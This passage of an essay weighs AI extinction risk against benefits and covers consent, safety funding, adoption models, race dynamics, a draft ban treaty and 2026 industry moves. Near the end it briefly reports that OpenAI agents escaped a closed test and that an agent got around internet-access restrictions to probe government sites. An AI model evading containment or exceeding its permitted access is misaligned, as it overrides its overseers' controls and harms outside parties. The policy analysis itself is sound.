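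Bostrom says in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die, which raises a further problem. Suppose a machine would certainly kill 96% of humanity, chosen at random, and give everyone else 1,400 years of life. Everyone's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56 (0.04 × 1,400), yet almost anyone would call switching it on mass murder. The gamble with a 96% chance of killing everyone offers each person the same odds, and is arguably worse, since the machine would leave about 330 million survivors who could rebuild.

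Bostrom replies that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that the machine would treat people very unequally. These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but they also mean that we can't decide whether to take the gamble from life expectancy alone. Jones mentions a similar limit of his own models, in which a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people.

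The table compares the limits. All but the last row compare adopting AI now with never adopting it.

| Whose lives count | What success brings | How value is measured | Greatest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 1,400 years of life | Every year counts equally | 97% |
| People alive today | 1,400 years of life | Each year counts 3% less than the last | 44% |
| People alive today | 60 years of life | Every year counts equally | 33% |
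| Present and future people, with discounting | 10% growth | Almost logarithmic utility | 35% |
| Present and future people, with discounting | 10% growth | Utility levels off | 4.9% |
| Present and future people, with discounting | 10% growth and half the mortality | Utility levels off | 29% |
| All future generations equally | A long, safe future | Humanity's chance of surviving | 1.4%, after nearly 40 years of waiting |

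Someone who puts the risk at 10% would therefore go ahead for the sake of longer life, but not for wealth alone if utility levels off as wealth grows. Someone who gives full weight to future generations would wait, even if equally hopeful about the cures.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

A surgeon who thinks an operation would lengthen a patient's life still has to ask the patient. Bostrom's surgery comparison therefore supports Haggstrom's demand that most of the world agree first. Haggstrom expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that they wouldn't accept even a 1% risk.

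Haggstrom considers it paternalistic to reply that people don't understand their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought about it carefully. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects using it to justify a 95% chance that everyone dies for the prospect of very long lives.

One reader told Haggstrom that he would certainly accept a 1% risk and would seriously consider 20%. Haggstrom answered that this didn't match his experience of ordinary people, though he admitted his evidence was anecdotal. He added that people should at least be asked for permission, and that it takes a lot of wishful thinking to put the present risk as low as 1%, or even 20%.

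Polls about slowing AI, such as the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, don't settle this disagreement, because someone who would accept a 20% risk and someone who would accept only 0.1% could both favour slowing it. A survey of risk tolerance would have to specify the benefits, the catastrophe and whether waiting was possible. Even then, the answer format might determine the result, as it did when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public how likely extinction from AI was.

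Even well-informed people would disagree, because delay affects them differently. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years. If research reduced a 10% risk by a tenth each year, waiting those ten years would lower it to 3.5%, so the wait is in that person's interest. Someone with a year to live would gain nothing from a safer launch in ten years. Bostrom's average of 40 years doesn't show this conflict, but he discusses it later in the paper, arguing that society should launch sooner if it gives priority to the worst off, since the old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

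That argument gives the sick a strong claim to be heard, but not necessarily a right to risk everyone else's lives. A dying patient can accept a dangerous operation because the operation endangers nobody else. If it had a 10% chance of killing everyone in the city, the patient's consent wouldn't be enough. But delaying AI also harms others, and children and people not yet born can't consent to either delaying or going ahead.

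Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders and the heads of AI companies to make the decision. They think these people's careers suggest an unusual willingness to take risks, and that competition may also make them feel they have no choice. Bostrom doubts that the decision will come from an ideally legitimate process, and thinks it is more useful to ask how people with some influence should try to nudge it. But if the people with influence are unusually willing to gamble, that is a reason to give the public more say before they launch anything.

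## What should follow from concern: spending, slowing or stopping

Someone who is convinced that the risk is real still has to choose what to do about it. The expected-value test asks whether a measure prevents more harm than it costs, but some measures also create new dangers. We can extend the test to include them:

(risk removed − risk added) × loss > cost.

A worldwide ban that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by the same amount would achieve nothing for someone who considers the two equally bad.

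### How much money goes into safety

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists estimates for other donors, including $350 million through Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Its estimates for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, though this may count some money twice because funders also give to one another.

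By comparison, Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts this year's worldwide investment in AI at about $1 trillion. Donors therefore give about $1 for safety for every $560 companies invest in AI. This ratio leaves out the AI companies' own safety work, but even if they spent ten times as much as the donors give, total safety spending would be only about 2% of the investment. Governments are unlikely to have made up the difference. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the United States put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants of every kind from 2013 to 2024.

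A small share doesn't prove that safety needs more money, because data centres cost far more than researchers. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's figures to argue that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times what the whole world spent in 2024. But the post puts world spending that year at just over $100 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone says it committed. The same target is about 160 to 840 times $1.8 billion, and it still depends on Jones's guess about how effective the spending would be.

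A more useful approach is to compare safety spending with other uses of the money. At the price of mosquito nets given earlier, spending $1.8 billion on safety saves as many lives as spending it on nets if the safety work lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1% needs to believe only that the work would remove about a 170th of that risk.

The next billion dollars spent on AI safety may achieve less than the last. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff writes that the main shortage is of people who can find good projects or start new ones, and that without them millions of dollars go unspent for another year. A reader replied that he could name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. The staff member answered that some groups want to find other donors,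 and that extra work can be useful without being among the best uses of the money. Whoever is right, a tenfold increase in spending would not quickly improve safety in proportion.

Another reader thought the funder's earlier grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight. Donors who want to make AI safer may end up helping to build the kind of AI they fear.

### A climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, take this worry much further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't save her, but it will help her climb higher, so she will fall further. It would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. They argue that safety work may do the same for AI:

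1. AI will certainly have a serious safety failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety work will make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't do safety work. Cappelen and his co-authors present the argument as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

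One objection to the optimistic view that safety work might prevent serious failures altogether is that fallible people have to write the code and enforce the rules. Another is that safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye.

The argument can hold even if failure isn't certain. Suppose that without safety work an early disaster would kill 100,000 people and frighten the world into giving up dangerous AI for good. Safety work would prevent that disaster but leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction later. Expected deaths would then rise from 100,000 to 8.2 million.

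The argument's weak point is its assumption that an early disaster would end the danger. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first attack to succeed will then be much worse. They answer that later AI disasters are not certain, and that an early one might make people careful enough to prevent them. We then have to ask whether a small disaster would reduce the risk more than safety work would. If the risk of extinction is 20%, and an early disaster has a one in four chance of removing it, the risk falls to 15%. Safety work that lowers the risk from 20% to 10% is better, even if it makes the first failure more likely to cause extinction.

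The premise that later failures are worse also has a limit. Once AI can kill everyone, a later failure can't be worse for people alive today, unless it brings something worse than death.

Some safety work does make AI more powerful. Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, which later made ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of users. A test that shows a model is too dangerous to release does much less to make AI more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues allow for something similar when they imagine handles fixed to the rock, which make the climb easier but also give a falling climber something to grab.

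The puzzle is therefore a reason to choose safety projects carefully, but it does little to justify giving them up. Anyone who is sure that the climber will fall should also try to get her down. Similarly, Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

### Why irreversible harm favours going slowly

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster shows that the new technology is harmful, some sectors that switched can't switch back, and the more powerful the technology is, the more damage it does. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less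 likely. A sector should switch when

extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of getting stuck × cost of getting stuck.

Suppose that a sector produces 1 unit a year with the old technology and would produce 1.2 with the new one. There is a 20% chance that the new technology is harmful, and if it is, a 10% chance each year that the disaster strikes. The sector then has a 50% chance of getting stuck with damage twice as large as its output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 4%, and people discount the future at 6%, getting stuck costs 85 units. The expected loss from using the new technology this year is

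20% × 10% × 50% × 85 = 0.85,

compared with extra output of only 0.2, so the sector should wait. After about nine years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 9% and its lead over the old one has grown, so the sector should switch. A sector where the damage would be five times its output should wait about 18 years. The safest uses come first, and adoption spreads as people become more confident.

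Surprisingly, a better technology can justify a longer wait. If the new technology improved by 5% a year instead of 4%, the first sector should wait nearly 12 years. The damage would grow faster too, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because other people bear part of the harm. They may even start with the wrong uses, since disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If governments can't do that, they may still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

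This model assumes that people learn about the danger by waiting. If they learn only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends an adjustable cap on how fast a developer can scale up, because this gives the best guaranteed result when regulators don't know how the developer learns or what it wants. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that regulators decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a closed trial first, and then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that taxes alone are not enough, because developers disagree about the risks and regulators can't see what each one believes.

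These policies work best for harms that people can notice early, while the damage is still small. A superintelligence that escaped from its developer, as OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test in July 2026, could do great harm before any other company had adopted it. Slowing adoption doesn't protect anyone from that. Governments would have to slow development too, which is much harder if developers are racing.

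### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

We can use numbers to test Tan's result that, in such a race, the size of a shared catastrophe gives neither developer a reason to wait. Suppose that firms A and B can each deploy a superintelligence at a cost of $0.1 trillion. It has an 80% chance of working, which earns the first firm $1 trillion, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each firm $10 trillion. If A expects B to deploy anyway, its expected results in trillions of dollars are:

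- Deploying first: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 = −1.3
- Waiting: −0.2 × 10 = −2

A loses less by deploying, and B reasons in the same way. Both would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then lose nothing. A worse catastrophe makes no difference to the choice:

| Cost of catastrophe to each firm | A deploys | A waits | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
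| $10 trillion | −1.3 | −2 | 0.7 |
| $100 trillion | −19.3 | −20 | 0.7 |

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases where firms deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has not to start one.

But the cost cancels out only because A is sure that B will deploy. If there is a 40% chance that B will hold back when A does, waiting costs A only $1.2 trillion on average (0.6 × 2), so waiting is better. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, even a 4% chance that B will hold back is enough (0.96 × 20 = 19.2). The worse the catastrophe, the less A needs to trust B. This makes agreements between developers more promising than Tan's result suggests, as long as each developer can check what the other is doing.

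Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work, because they leave the reward for deploying unchanged. One of his remedies is to require developers to deposit money, which they forfeit if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. The money has to be collected beforehand because nobody could collect it after an extinction. In the example, a guaranteed loss of $0.7 trillion would remove the advantage of deploying. Tan's formula calls for a liability of twice the cost of the catastrophe. He admits that nobody could pay that much, but argues that smaller sums would still help.

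His other main remedy is for the winner to share the prize. If the losing firm received about 44% of it, neither firm would gain by deploying first. Inspections could also reassure a firm that its rival is far behind. But near the end of the race they could alarm it instead, and a firm that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

### Should governments ban superintelligence?

Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop before anyone builds superintelligence, because they expect it to kill everyone if developers use anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to do this, written by their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training any new model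 with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars.

The treaty would also restrict research, although its drafters say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵), too few to need approval under the treaty.

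**Could countries evade the treaty?** Training the most advanced systems takes thousands of expensive chips, which few companies can make. The treaty would keep any group of more than 16 top chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. These measures would make a large secret project hard to hide today, but new methods that needed far fewer chips would make one much harder to detect. A country could also openly leave the treaty and restart quickly with the chips it had kept.

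A partial ban would achieve much less. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country might catch up within a few years.

Enforcing the ban could lead to war. The treaty starts with diplomacy and sanctions but lets countries use stronger means to disrupt a forbidden project. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If its owner had nuclear weapons, the attack could start a war that killed more people than the data centre probably would have. To be worthwhile, the ban would have to lower the risk from AI by more than it raised the risk of such a war.

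**Would it concentrate power?** Governments would track chips and watch researchers, and Scher and colleagues accept that rulers could abuse these powers. They reply that, without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is only a few years away and would obey its owners, but weaker if it is several decades away, because people would live under the surveillance long before it protected them from anything.

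**Would it last too long?** The drafters say the halt might last decades. They would end it only after alignment researchers had succeeded for years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. They concede that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to rely on that. In an earlier invented example, each month of delay led to 850,000 deaths. At that rate, a five-year halt would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused, and a 20-year halt by 2.5 points.

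Someone who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably accept the longer halt, but at 1% the benefit to people alive today wouldn't justify 20 years, even if the halt removed the whole risk. The benefit to future generations might still justify it. Fewer people would die during the halt if specialised medical AI delivered many of the cures in the meantime.

Bostrom would wait until developers have a finished system and then pause briefly. Scher and colleagues think this is too late, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and once somebody has trained a dangerous one, governments have to control its use as well. Others hope that AI will soon do much of the alignment research, so that a short pause is enough. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because a system clever enough to solve alignment may already be dangerous.

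### What companies and governments did in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on their pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators can tell each company what its rivals are doing, but they don't slow anyone down by themselves. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Tan's model predicts a developer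 would.

Yet OpenAI did pause without waiting for its rivals. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It paused again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). These pauses don't fit a race in which nobody ever waits. A likely explanation is that a company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Unlike extinction, these consequences don't fall equally on its rivals.

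The American government refused to slow AI. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Good auditors might still catch some dangerous systems, but the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or reduce the reward for being first.

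The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks. Scher and colleagues want governments to start with steps like these, which build confidence and transparency, before negotiating limits on training.
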